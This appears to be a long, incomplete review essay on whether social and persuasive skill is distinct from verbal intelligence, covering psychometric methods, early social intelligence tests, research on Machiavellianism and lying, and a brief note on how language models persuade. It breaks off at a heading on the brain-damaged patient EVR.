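# Whether persuasive and social skill is distinct from verbal intelligence in humans, and what follows for language models

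## What would show that social skill and verbal intelligence are distinct

Psychologists have disagreed since 1920 about whether social skill is a separate ability or just intelligence, especially verbal intelligence, applied to people. Everyday life seems to favour a separate ability, since many people have met someone who is brilliant at taking apart arguments in writing but cannot win over a colleague. Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who proposed the idea of social intelligence that year, observed that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman, an example that Macmillan's textbook chapter *Emotional Intelligence* repeats.

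Such cases prove little by themselves. The writer may understand the colleague well but not care about getting along. People are also less likely to remember brilliant writers who get on with their colleagues, so the cases they recall are a biased sample. Settling the question requires agreeing on definitions and then measuring both abilities.

### The abilities in question

Verbal intelligence is the ability measured by tests of vocabulary, verbal comprehension and reasoning in words. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman traced this pattern to a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, which research on work usually calls general mental ability. He thought that each test reflected *g* plus something specific to that test. Later researchers showed that tests also cluster into groups,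 and *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) describes the hierarchical models that followed, which place group factors between *g* and the individual tests. Verbal ability is one of those group factors. A social test may therefore correlate with vocabulary because it requires skill with words, or because both tests draw on *g*.

Thorndike defined social intelligence as the ability to understand other people and to act "wisely in human relations". Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, found only one later definition that included both parts; the others cover either insight into moods and motives or success in getting along. Here, social skill means only the second part, effective behaviour toward other people. Someone can judge correctly how others feel and still say the wrong thing to them. In Weis and Süß's proposed model, understanding contributes to social behaviour, but so do personality,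 mood, aims and the demands of the situation. Knowing about people, wanting to influence them and succeeding are therefore different things, and a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of another.

Persuasion is the social skill with the clearest result, since the listener either changes their mind or doesn't. Generic persuasion relies on arguments, facts or style that would work on most listeners. Targeted persuasion means finding out what a particular person knows and wants, and using it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, give the example of talking someone into a vegan diet. A speaker could recite the best-known arguments with some striking statistics, or could first learn whether the listener cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, and build the case on the answer.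 The second approach uses theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and predict their behaviour from that.

Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, because these write fluently and argue well. Moore and colleagues point out that a model can succeed in an open-ended persuasion task by using stock arguments, rhetoric or new facts, without considering the listener's state of mind. If verbal and social ability are distinct in people, a model might likewise be articulate and analytical yet poor at persuading a particular person.

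### Three senses of "distinct"

Social skill and verbal intelligence are statistically distinct if people's verbal scores only weakly predict their social scores. They are distinct in mechanism if they rely on different processes in the mind or brain, and distinct in acquisition if a person can gain either without the other.

Two abilities can be distinct in one sense but not in another. Lung capacity and grip strength are correlated across a population because large bodies tend to have more of both, yet they depend on different parts of the body. Many people speak Portuguese but not Finnish, or the reverse, but this doesn't show that the brain has unrelated machinery for learning the two. Correlations also reflect only how people differ. If all healthy adults had some social mechanism to about the same degree, their test scores would not reveal it, and researchers would notice it only in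 someone who had lost it or never had it.

Within each sense, distinctness comes in degrees. In *Sibling Constructs*, Lawson and Robins (2021) warn against forcing a yes-or-no verdict on psychological traits that overlap, and they describe two old errors that tempt researchers to do so. The "jingle" fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the "jangle" fallacy is assuming that they differ because their names do. Research on social ability is prone to both. A questionnaire about one's own ease at parties and a timed test of reading faces can both be called measures of social intelligence, while a test of "social insight" might really be a vocabulary test under a new name.

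### Correlation, and two reasons to distrust a low one

The simplest evidence is the correlation between scores on a social test and a verbal test. The coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variance that the two sets of scores have in common. Lawson and Robins suggest, as a rough scale, that measures of related but separate traits typically correlate at .20 to .60, while values above .80 often mean that two tests measure the same thing. They treat these ranges only as guides. Measures of anxiety and depression correlate as highly as .70, and psychologists still have good reasons to keep the two apart.

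A low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because error in the tests pulls it down. The reliability of a test is the proportion of the variance in its scores that does not come from measurement error. If a test has low reliability, its scores are partly noise, and noise correlates with nothing. Schumacker (1996), in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives Spearman's correction, which estimates the correlation that two error-free tests would have shown:

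corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose a social test with a reliability of .60 correlates at .30 with a vocabulary test whose reliability is .90. To correct for measurement error, we divide .30 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The product is .54 and its square root is about .73, so the corrected correlation is about .41. The correction raises the shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, from 9% to about 17%. Most of the variance remains unshared, so in this case the argument for statistical distinctness still holds.

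If the tests were worse, with reliabilities of .30 and .50, the same observed correlation of .30 would become about .77 after correction, or 60% shared variance, and the social test would look much more like a second test of verbal intelligence. Researchers therefore cannot establish distinctness with an unreliable social test, however low its correlation with IQ. For this reason, *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) defines discriminant validity, a test's separateness from tests of other things, as a correlation that is low enough after correction for measurement error. Schumacker notes that the correction does not improve the tests or their power to predict, and that it sometimes yields impossible values above 1.

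Testing a narrow group of people can also lower a correlation. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) gives the example of college students. Universities select for intelligence, so students differ less in it than the general population does, and this weakens its correlation with anything else researchers measure in them. If everyone in a group had the same verbal score, that score could not correlate with anything. Much of psychology relies on student volunteers, and verbal and social scores could correlate weakly among them but more strongly among adults in general.

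Researchers can correct for this too if they know how the spread of scores in the sample compares with that in the population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015) reports that the correction about doubles the correlation when the sample's standard deviation is half the population's. The same article describes a weakness in both corrections. Few of the original studies report the necessary figures, so reviewers extrapolate from the few that do. Reviewers must also decide which population they mean. For a study of employees, it might be everyone who applied for the job, whose abilities probably vary less than the general public's.

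Selection can produce an apparent trade-off between verbal and social skill. If a firm hires people who are either very articulate or very good with others, its articulate employees will tend to be worse with people than their colleagues, even though no such pattern exists among the applicants.

Test format can also push the correlation either way. A written test of social understanding is also a reading test, which raises its correlation with vocabulary. Self-ratings can lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to social ability, because they record what people think they typically do, while intelligence tests record the best they can do. The classic remedy, which Rönkkö and Cho trace to Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959, is to measure each trait by several methods. Written and video tests of social understanding should correlate with each other more strongly than the written social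 test correlates with a written vocabulary test. If they don't, the format affects the scores more than the trait does.

### Factor analysis

When people take many tests, researchers can use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations among the tests. Suppose a few hundred people take three verbal tests and three social ones. A researcher fits one model with a single factor behind all six tests and another with separate verbal and social factors, then compares how well each reproduces the data. If two factors do no better than one, the social tests probably measure the same ability as the verbal tests. If two factors do better, the model also estimates the correlation between them, largely free of the error in any single test. A hierarchical model can then show how much of each factor comes from *g*.

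Social tests that correlate weakly with vocabulary are evidence of a separate social ability only if they correlate more strongly with one another. Otherwise, they show no sign of measuring a common ability. The choice of tests also matters. If all the social tests use photographs and all the verbal tests use print, a second factor may reflect skill with pictures. So does the choice of statistical model. Lawson and Robins caution that bifactor models, a popular type that gives every test both a general and a specific factor, are statistically biased to fit well even where a simpler model would do. Finally, factors summarise differences among people, so two clean factors would show that verbal and social ability are statistically distinct, but not what mental processes are involved in each.

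### Incremental validity

Employers care less about factors than about results, and they would want to know whether adding a social test to the intelligence test they already use improves their predictions. A measure's incremental validity is how much it improves the prediction of an outcome when added to another measure. For example, a social test has incremental validity if it and an intelligence test together predict sales better than the intelligence test alone.

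Claims that one measure predicts an outcome over and above another are easy to get wrong. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people drown in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, ice cream sales and drownings correlate at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly removes the link (−.02). But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of .40, leaves a correlation of .33, so ice cream seems to predict drowning over and above heat. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make the error more likely, because they give the analysis more power to detect the part of the heat effect that the ratings missed.

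The same problem arises with verbal intelligence in the place of heat. A researcher might control for verbal intelligence with a short, noisy vocabulary test and find that a written social test still predicts job performance. The social test may do so only because it is a second measure of verbal intelligence that picks up what the vocabulary test missed. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that take unreliability into account. Few claims of incremental validity rest on such models.

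How much a social measure adds depends on the outcome being predicted. It might improve predictions of sales but not of exam marks. Even a sound improvement may not reflect an ability. A questionnaire that identifies people who enjoy influencing others could improve a sales forecast because those people make more calls.

### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists try to examine mechanism directly, which none of the methods so far does, by studying people in whom one ability has failed. They look for dissociations, in which one ability is impaired while another is intact, as when brain damage severely impairs a patient's social judgment but leaves their IQ normal. By the criteria in *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury* (2018), a patient shows a dissociation only if they score below healthy people on one task and perform normally on the other.

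A single dissociation could be explained by the failed task being harder, so that any damage would have shown there first. A double dissociation, with cases in both directions, largely rules this out. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) uses the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area in the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The equivalent evidence here would be some patients who lose social skill but keep verbal intelligence, and others who show the reverse.

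Researchers dispute how much follows from such a pair. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites a literature showing that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks with no separable components, so the pair need not mean that the brain has a social module and a verbal module. Ramminger and colleagues add that lesions seldom affect only one function, and that an examiner structures a test session and keeps the patient on task, which nobody does in ordinary life. A patient who does well on an IQ test but badly with friends and employers may therefore have lost the capacity to organise behaviour without help, which would affect far more than dealings with people.

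### Response to training

Experiments can test whether people can acquire one ability without the other. For example, a researcher could randomly assign people to a persuasion course or a comparison group and test both abilities before and after. If the trained group persuades better but its verbal scores have not changed, people can improve at persuasion without becoming more verbally intelligent. Lawson and Robins include such independent change among their ten criteria for telling related traits apart. Experiments have the advantage that the researcher causes the difference rather than observing one that already exists.

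Training that improves social skill without raising verbal scores would be only limited evidence that the two are distinct. Chess lessons improve people's chess and presumably leave their vocabulary unchanged, yet few would conclude that chess requires a faculty separate from intelligence. A course might also teach a script that works in the classroom exercise but fails with a new listener, or make people more willing to try without making them any better. A more demanding design would test trainees on strangers who want different things and check whether the trainees with the highest verbal scores gain the most. If they do, verbal intelligence affects how fast people learn social skill, even though the skill itself comes from practice.

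## 1920 to 1983: the first tests of social intelligence

In 1920 Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into abstract intelligence for dealing with ideas, mechanical intelligence for objects, and social intelligence for people. He doubted that anyone could test social intelligence on paper, because he argued that it requires real people to respond to, time to adjust to them, and the use of face, voice and gesture. Most researchers over the next sixty years still used printed tests because they were cheap and hundreds of people could take them at once.

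### The George Washington test

The best-known early test came from Fred Moss, a psychologist at George Washington University. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that 1,200 students there had just taken it, so that Moss could find out which of them were good mixers and would "get along in the world". He had already tried it on several thousand people. *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, a 1927 Scientific American article by Moss and his colleague Thelma Hunt, analysed the scores of 7,000 people.

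According to Weis and Süß, the shortened version has five parts. Test-takers choose solutions to social problems, mark statements about human behaviour as true or false, and pick the best ending for a joke. They study photographs of people and later find them in a larger set. In Recognition of the Mental States Behind Words, they read a remark and decide which of four emotions it expresses. An item might give the remark "I suppose you think that's funny" and offer annoyance, grief, curiosity and pride.

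Every part of the test except the photographs is a reading task. A good vocabulary helps test-takers name emotions, and verbal reasoning helps them rule out the weaker endings to a joke. They don't have to calm an angry customer or notice that a listener has lost interest.

Edward Thorndike's son Robert reviewed the test with Saul Stein in 1937. They concluded that it depended so much on skill with words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence hid any differences in social ability. They doubted "whether any test which is predominantly verbal can measure social ability".

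The correlations support them. Weis and Süß report correlations of up to .70 between the George Washington test and verbal intelligence. The George Washington test is fairly reliable, at about .88, so measurement error hides little of the overlap. If we assume a reliability of .90 for the verbal test, Spearman's correction raises .70 to about .79, or 62% shared variance. That is close to the level at which two tests often turn out to measure the same thing.

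The test's high correlation with verbal intelligence matters more because the test did not agree with other measures of social ability. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, found that in studies from 1927 to 1968, written social tests correlated highly with intelligence tests and only weakly with one another. In 1995, Wong and colleagues gave 134 people the test's section on mental states behind words and a separate test of matching facial expressions. Both are supposed to measure how well people read others, but they correlated at only .06.

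Researchers kept using the George Washington test into the early 1960s. In *History, Her Story*, Frank Landy calls much of this work a "largely mindless" search for anything that correlated with it. He writes that most serious specialists in mental testing had dismissed it by 1960.

### Pictures, cartoons and recordings

J. P. Guilford, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, still pursued the idea. His model of the intellect crossed five mental operations with four kinds of content and six kinds of product, which gave 120 separate abilities. Thirty of them dealt with other people's behaviour. Maureen O'Sullivan, who ran this part of the project, recalls in a reply printed with Landy's article that she and Richard de Mille built 23 tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings. They used 47 tests in all to look for the abilities the model predicted, and published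 six of their own.

Most of the published tests involve little reading. In Expression Grouping, people look at three facial expressions and choose a fourth that belongs with them. In Missing Cartoons, they fill a gap in a comic strip. The exception is Social Translations, which gives a sentence that one person says to another, such as a parent telling a child "I don't think so", and asks people to choose another pair between whom the same words would have a different meaning. The options include a teacher speaking to a student and a student speaking to a teacher.

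At first the tests seemed to measure something distinct from IQ. In 1966, O'Sullivan and Guilford reported that scores had no substantial correlations with general intelligence. Lee Cronbach, whose criticism had helped greatly to end earlier research on how people judge one another, accepted in 1970 that at least one of their factors was clearly unique.

Results from Guilford's own circle were soon less favourable. Hoepfner (1973), in *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence*, concluded from two validation studies that people with high verbal intelligence could do well on the tests without a special ability to understand behaviour. Some people of lower intelligence also scored very high, which is some evidence for a separate ability, because they must have found the answers in some other way. But the tests would fail to identify someone who is articulate and bad with people, since that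 person could reason their way to a good score. In another study that Hoepfner describes, the tests correlated at about .50 with junior-college grades, as one would expect of an intelligence test.

In 1991, Riggio and colleagues gave American students the four tests of the 1976 edition, along with verbal tests that included the vocabulary section of a standard IQ test. All four social tests loaded on the same factor as vocabulary. Social Translations, the only one of the four presented in words, had the highest correlations with verbal ability, which looks like good evidence that format matters. The table lists each test's correlations with two estimates of its reliability, one from O'Sullivan and Guilford's group and one from a later study by Barchard.

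| Test | Material | Correlation with verbal tests | Reliability, original | Reliability, Barchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression Grouping | Pictures | .19 to .29 | .62 | .20 |
| Missing Cartoons | Pictures | .21 to .45 | .77 | .57 |
| Cartoon Prediction | Pictures | .23 to .33 | .79 | .46 |
| Social Translations | Words | .43 to .52 | .86 | .71 |

However, Social Translations is also the most reliable of the four tests, and that alone would raise its correlations. We can correct the highest correlation in each row for unreliability, again assuming a reliability of .90 for the verbal test. The original reliabilities give .59 for Social Translations and .39 for Expression Grouping, so the test in words still overlaps more with verbal ability. Barchard's reliabilities give .65 and .68, so the picture test no longer overlaps less. Part of the early success in separating social tests from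 IQ may therefore have come from measurement error.

The tests were also difficult to score. A panel of experts had agreed on the right answers, but the German psychologist Probst objected in 1982 that an isolated face or gesture has no single correct reading. A smile can mean happiness or irony, depending on what has just happened.

The project ended in the early 1970s, though no one had refuted it. O'Sullivan recalls that she had other things to do with her life, that video equipment was clumsy and expensive, and that the profession had lost interest in hidden abilities.

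### Keating against Ford and Tisak

Daniel Keating looked for social intelligence again in 1978, using three social tests and three conventional intelligence tests. All three social tests were verbal. One was the Chapin Social Insight Test, in which the test-taker reads descriptions of situations and chooses the most logical explanation. In one item, a man buys an expensive car and gives several reasons, and the test-taker picks from four options the reason he did not give.

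Weis and Süß report that the social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the intelligence tests, and that factor analysis found no coherent social factor. The social tests were also no better than the intelligence tests at predicting how well people functioned socially. Keating concluded that the supposed domain of social intelligence "lacks empirical coherency".

Keating's measure of social functioning was weak. Kang and colleagues say it was the Social Maturity Index, a score derived from a personality questionnaire, but Weis and Süß describe it as peer reports. Either way, Keating did not observe anyone dealing with another person. His results count against the written tests but leave open whether social skill itself is separate from intelligence.

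Martin Ford and Marie Tisak did observe people in their 1983 study of more than 600 high-school students. They interviewed the students, and judges rated how effectively each one spoke, how well the answers fitted the questions, and whether the nonverbal behaviour was appropriate. Ford and Tisak also collected ratings of social skill from the students themselves and from others. This time the social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic ability, and they formed a separate factor.

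Kang and colleagues report that the other social measures explained 18% of the variance in the interview ratings and the academic tests explained 13%, which correspond to correlations of about .42 and .36. So academic ability predicted conduct in the interview almost as well as the social measures did, perhaps because speaking effectively is partly a verbal skill. Each percentage probably describes one set of measures used alone. If so, the variance they explain overlaps, and we can't tell from them how much the social measures would add to a prediction that already used the academic tests.

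The social factor might not be an ability, either. Confident, outgoing students could impress interviewers, get high ratings from classmates and rate themselves highly. These scores would correlate even if such students were no better than others at working out what people want.

Two other projects from these years observed behaviour. Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient, and raters noted whether the "doctor" put the patient at ease, asked about emotional problems and explained decisions, among other things. Few of these ratings correlated substantially with academic ability, and some correlated negatively. Stricker (1983), in *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability*, tested college students with videotaped scenes in which a subordinate talks to a superior. The students replied aloud as the superior, and in another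 section they described the situation in writing. When Stricker and Rock used the instrument again in 1990, the written section correlated at .30 with verbal ability. But their social measures correlated with one another at only −.08 to .37, so observing behaviour did not guarantee finding a common social ability.

### How far test format explains the overlap

Throughout the period, written tests about people correlated more strongly with verbal tests than measures of behaviour did. One explanation is that knowledge about people depends on verbal and general intelligence, while effective behaviour also depends on other things. Another is that written tests resemble one another whatever their subject, because they all require reading, present a well-defined problem and usually have one right answer. According to Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer (1996), whose argument Weis and Süß adopt, social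 tasks overlap more with academic ones when they are highly structured or the material is unfamiliar. A printed paragraph about a quarrel is both highly structured and unfamiliar to someone used to handling quarrels in person.

Shared format certainly has some effect on how much tests overlap. MacCann (2006) varied the answer format in tests of emotional ability and academic intelligence, and found more overlap when the two kinds of test used the same format. In a study by Brown and Anthony (1990), the measures grouped almost entirely by method. Intelligence tests formed one factor, peer ratings a second and self-ratings a third, and each set of ratings mixed social behaviour with personality.

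A common format can make two abilities look alike, but using different formats can also make a single ability look like two. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to Ford and Tisak, who measured academic ability with conventional tests and social ability largely with ratings. The separate factors Ford and Tisak found could reflect this difference in method as well as a difference between the abilities.

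Using a test without words does not settle whether social skill is distinct from verbal intelligence. Barnes and Sternberg (1989) showed people photographs of pairs and asked which were real couples and which were strangers posing as couples. In a sample of 40, scores correlated at only .08 to .14 with intelligence tests. But they also correlated at only .14 with a companion test that asked which of two people in a photograph was the other's supervisor. The couples test had a reliability of .34, so it may have been too noisy to correlate much with anything.

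In a series of studies from 1995, Jeanne Day and her colleagues at the University of Notre Dame used Campbell and Fiske's remedy: they measured each ability in several formats and estimated the effect of format separately. In the first study, Wong and colleagues combined written tests, picture tests and ratings, and filmed men and women meeting for the first time. Even after accounting for format, social perception, or skill at reading others, correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (.67) than with effective behaviour in the filmed meetings (.54).

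The .67 needs some caution because the written and pictorial tests of social perception correlated at .06, which is a poor basis for a single factor. Later studies in the series had mixed results. Jones and Day (1997) could not separate social knowledge from academic problem solving, but could separate the ability to think of many interpretations of an ambiguous social scene. In 2000, Lee and colleagues estimated the correlation between broad social and academic factors at .37, but a model that set it to zero fitted the data about as well. In every study where the group tested a model that merged all the social and academic abilities into one, that model did not fit.

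Shared test format therefore explains some of the overlap that Robert Thorndike, Stein and Keating found, but probably not all of it. In several of the studies that allow for format, knowledge about people is still closely related to general intelligence. There is much less evidence on social skill. Only one of the six social abilities that Day's group examined, the one in the filmed meetings, involved watching people deal with each other.

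## From 1970: Machiavellianism and intelligence

The early tests mostly measured what people know about others. In 1955 the psychologist Richard Christie began to study people who want to control others. He had noticed that researchers had written a great deal about the followers of extremist movements but very little about the leaders. He supposed that a manipulator would feel little for other people, care little about conventional morality, have no serious mental illness and hold no ideology very strongly. In 1970 he and Florence Geis published *Studies in Machiavellianism*, a collection of 38 studies that made Machiavellianism the name of a personality trait.

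### The scale and the ten-dollar game

Christie and his colleagues wrote statements that Niccolò Machiavelli might have made, asked people how far they agreed, and kept the statements that best separated one person from another. Their standard questionnaire, the Mach-IV, has 20 of these statements. Agreeing that you shouldn't tell anyone the real reason for an action unless doing so is useful raises the score, while agreeing that "most people are basically good and kind" lowers it. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* counts nine statements about deceiving others, nine about a cynical view of human nature and two about morality.

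The same article describes the scale as a measure of competence in "Machiavellian Intelligence", which is a good example of the jingle fallacy. Answering the questionnaire doesn't require reading another person or changing that person's mind. Someone can agree that flattery is useful and still be so bad at it that they offend people.

Christie and Geis therefore watched how high scorers behaved. In the Ten Dollar Game, three players had ten one-dollar bills, which would go to any two of them who could agree on a split. The third player got nothing. Each group had one high, one middle and one low scorer on the scale. If their scores had made no difference, each would have won $3.33 on average. The high scorers averaged $5.57, the middle scorers $3.14 and the low scorers $1.29.

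This looks like a difference in skill, because the players had nothing to bargain with but talk, but it could also be a difference in scruples. A player who feels bound by a deal will lose money to one who drops a partner as soon as the third player offers more, even if the two are equally persuasive. According to *Machiavellianism and Adult Attachment in General Interpersonal Relationships and Close Relationships*, Christie and Geis thought that high and low scorers differed mainly in how much emotion they invest in other people. They called the high scorers' type the "cool syndrome" and the low scorers' type the "soft touch".

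High scorers have also done well in later games. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* describes one in which they made more profit by constantly watching their opponent and adjusting their moves. In another game, players divided money between themselves and someone else. High scorers gave the least when the other person could not punish them, and much more when punishment was possible. Playing this way requires close attention to incentives, but not the ability to persuade anyone.

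Outside the laboratory, high scorers do less well. According to *Angels and Demons*, they can perform well at work, especially where they have room to bend the rules, but their supervisors usually rate them below other employees. Colleagues remember how someone has treated them, unlike strangers in a ten-dollar game, who have no past dealings to go on. The scale may also favour one style of manipulation. *On the Manipulative Behavior of Low Machiavellians* (Shepperd and Socherman, 1997) suggests that high scorers are too domineering to use tactics that require looking weak, such as pretending to be incompetent so that an opponent relaxes.

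### Evil geniuses or compensators

Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about how Machiavellianism relates to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that manipulators are more intelligent than other people, perhaps because intelligence helps them avoid the consequences of treating others badly. The compensation hypothesis is that they are less intelligent, and manipulate because they cannot get what they want in ways that society values more.

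O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested both predictions for the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients. The results fit neither prediction. The average correlations between general mental ability and the three traits all lay between −.05 and .03. For Machiavellianism, they estimated a correlation of .079 among students and −.043 among other adults. That difference was statistically significant, but even the student correlation amounts to only 0.6% shared variance.

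Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covered 143 studies, but 192 of the 222 effect sizes concerned psychopathy. Only 15 concerned Machiavellianism. These came from 1,901 people and showed an average correlation with intelligence of .024 (95% confidence interval −.02 to .07). Michels also looked at verbal and nonverbal intelligence separately, since skill with words might help manipulators in conversation and abstract reasoning might help them plan, but the results did not differ meaningfully between the two. These studies suggest that people who are willing to manipulate others are about as good with words as anyone else.

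Measurement error is unlikely to explain why the correlation is so small. Michels included only studies in which both tests had a reliability of at least .60. Even if every test had a reliability of exactly .60, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation only from .024 to .04.

Narrow samples are harder to rule out. When Michels pooled the raw data from seven studies of psychopathy, the correlation with intelligence was −.32, although most of the studies had found about −.1 on their own. Each sample may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation. Alternatively, the samples may have differed in both psychopathy and intelligence for some unrelated reason. Michels could not run the same check for Machiavellianism because there were few studies and their tests were too different to combine.

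One 2018 study did find a link between Machiavellianism and intelligence. *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) reports that Christopher Kowalski of the University of Western Ontario and his colleagues tested 128 Polish high-school students and found that those with higher Machiavellianism scores tended to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Kowalski suggested that earlier researchers had missed the link because they mostly measured learned knowledge.

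If Kowalski were right, nonverbal reasoning tests should show a stronger relation than verbal ones, but Michels found no such pattern. Kowalski's sample was also small. If there were no true relation, about one in twenty studies of 128 people would still find a correlation stronger than .17, positive or negative. Kowalski urged caution and noted that the students had above-average IQs. His result justifies a larger study of fluid intelligence, but it does not outweigh the two meta-analyses.

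### What a zero correlation shows

Machiavellianism measures willingness to manipulate people rather than skill at it, so these results don't show that social skill is unrelated to intelligence.

The zero correlation between Machiavellianism and verbal intelligence doesn't show whether success at persuasion depends on verbal intelligence. Even if success depended entirely on verbal intelligence, so that articulate manipulators usually got their way and inarticulate ones usually failed, the correlation would still be zero if both kinds were equally common. The correlation could also be zero if persuasion and verbal intelligence were unrelated.

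Michels makes a similar point about the trait itself. Complex manipulation may well require high intelligence, but the people who attempt it don't necessarily have it. Michels therefore rejects the question of how people with dark personalities manage to manipulate others without being cleverer. The question assumes that they succeed, and Michels sees no convincing evidence that they get ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the winnings in the Ten Dollar Game, unless those came from a lack of scruples in a setting that rewarded it.

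Studies have only approximately established that willingness to manipulate is independent of intelligence. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a curved relationship. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest the relationship may be curved, with moderately manipulative people being the most intelligent and those at both extremes less so. Michels looked for curves only in the psychopathy data and found none worth reporting.

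A better test would measure players' verbal intelligence before they play something like the ten-dollar game. Researchers could then check whether, among players with the same Machiavellianism score, those with higher verbal intelligence win more. They could then repeat the game with different partners to see whether the same people keep winning.

The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, which is easy to confuse with the personality research, is that primates evolved their intelligence largely because it helped them outmanoeuvre other members of their group. General intelligence and social skill should then overlap, since one would have evolved to serve the other. The hypothesis is about why a species has an ability, so a lack of correlation between people's cynicism and their IQ is not evidence against it.

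### Reading emotions

People who score higher on Machiavellianism tend to score lower on tests of emotional intelligence, where a special gift for understanding people might show up. Ability tests pose emotional problems that have better and worse answers, while trait tests ask people to rate themselves. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, combined 13 samples with 4,748 people. After correction for measurement error, Machiavellianism correlated with emotional intelligence at −.29 overall, −.31 for ability tests and −.27 for self-ratings. Tsirimokou, Richardson and Palaskas (2021), in *Emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism*, estimated the correlation at −.25 from 29 studies.

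So people who are more willing to manipulate others tend to do somewhat worse on emotional intelligence tests, even though they are no less intelligent. This suggests that these tests measure something besides general intelligence, though not necessarily an ability. One test that Tsirimokou and colleagues describe asks people to recommend an action for a character in a difficult situation. A cynic might know which action would calm everyone down but choose another because they wouldn't want to calm people down.

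A correlation of −.29 also leaves room for many exceptions, and people who have both the willingness and the skill may be especially likely to manipulate. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* examined this combination using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people judge mental states from photographs of eyes. Among German women with medium or high scores on the test, those higher in Machiavellianism used more emotionally manipulative tactics. Among women with low scores, the relation was not significant. The finding is fragile because the interaction was only borderline significant and explained about 2% of the variance. The study also measured how much the women manipulated people, but not how well they did it.

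### Who lies convincingly

Studies of lying come closer to measuring success. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, recruited 400 Polish adults and picked two divisive topics on which each had a clear position. On one topic, participants spoke for at least two minutes in favour of their real view and again for the opposite view, with no time to prepare. On the other, they did the same in writing. They knew others would try to guess their true opinions. Three judges then read each statement or transcript and decided whether it was sincere.

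Participants also took a test of fluid intelligence based on abstract patterns, and a verbal fluency test that gave them a minute to name animals and another to list words beginning with "p". Those with higher fluid intelligence told more believable spoken lies, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in credibility. Fluid intelligence made no difference to the credibility of written lies, perhaps because everyone had time to plan and revise. Verbal fluency did not improve predictions of credibility for either kind of lie.

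This is some evidence that quick reasoning helps people make up a convincing story on the spot, and that producing words quickly does not. It is weaker evidence about verbal intelligence as a whole, because listing animals tests neither vocabulary nor reasoning in words. But the judges were more likely to believe statements that were longer, more abstract and more complex in grammar and vocabulary. Because the judges read transcripts and could not ask questions, the participants had no chance to find out what a particular judge would believe, so a good liar in this experiment was someone whose words would convince most readers.

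Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues describe an earlier and much smaller experiment. In 2020, Michels and two co-authors asked 55 people to tell three stories about their own lives, one of them false, and counted how many raters failed to spot the false one. Success at lying was unrelated to the dark triad or to intelligence, measured with a battery that included verbal comprehension. With only 55 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that the Polish study found.

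People with dark personalities lie more often and tend to think they are good at it. If the 2020 result holds, they are wrong about this, and practice has not made them better liars. This is the clearest sign in this research that willingness to lie and skill at lying are separate.

Lying could also distort the research on Machiavellianism. In a 2005 study that Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite, more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to match what an employer wanted. A clever manipulator might give harmless answers on the Mach-IV, which would hide a positive correlation with intelligence. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend that researchers also ask people who know the test-taker. The problem is probably smaller in anonymous studies, where an honest answer can't hurt the test-taker.

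### Political skill

Organisational psychologists have tried to measure how skilled people are at influencing others. In 2005, Gerald Ferris and his colleagues introduced the Political Skill Inventory, a questionnaire in which employees rate themselves on 18 statements about how well they understand people at work, influence them, build networks and come across as sincere. The statements are about ability, so unlike on the Mach-IV, people can score highly without being cynical. Ferris and his colleagues regard political skill as distinct from general mental ability, and scores on the inventory have little correlation with scores on intelligence tests.

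The inventory relies on self-ratings, so that low correlation might appear even if influence depended heavily on intelligence. Some employees who rate themselves as persuasive will be right, while others will resemble the confident liars, and the inventory cannot be used to distinguish them. Asking colleagues for ratings would help, although they may credit someone with influence because they like the person or because the person has a senior job. A stricter check would be to count how often people change someone's mind.

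## From 1985: brain damage that impairs social judgment but spares IQ

Researchers have also looked for a separate social ability by studying people with brain damage. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who still had a superior IQ after brain surgery but could no longer keep a job, his savings or a marriage.

### Patient EVR

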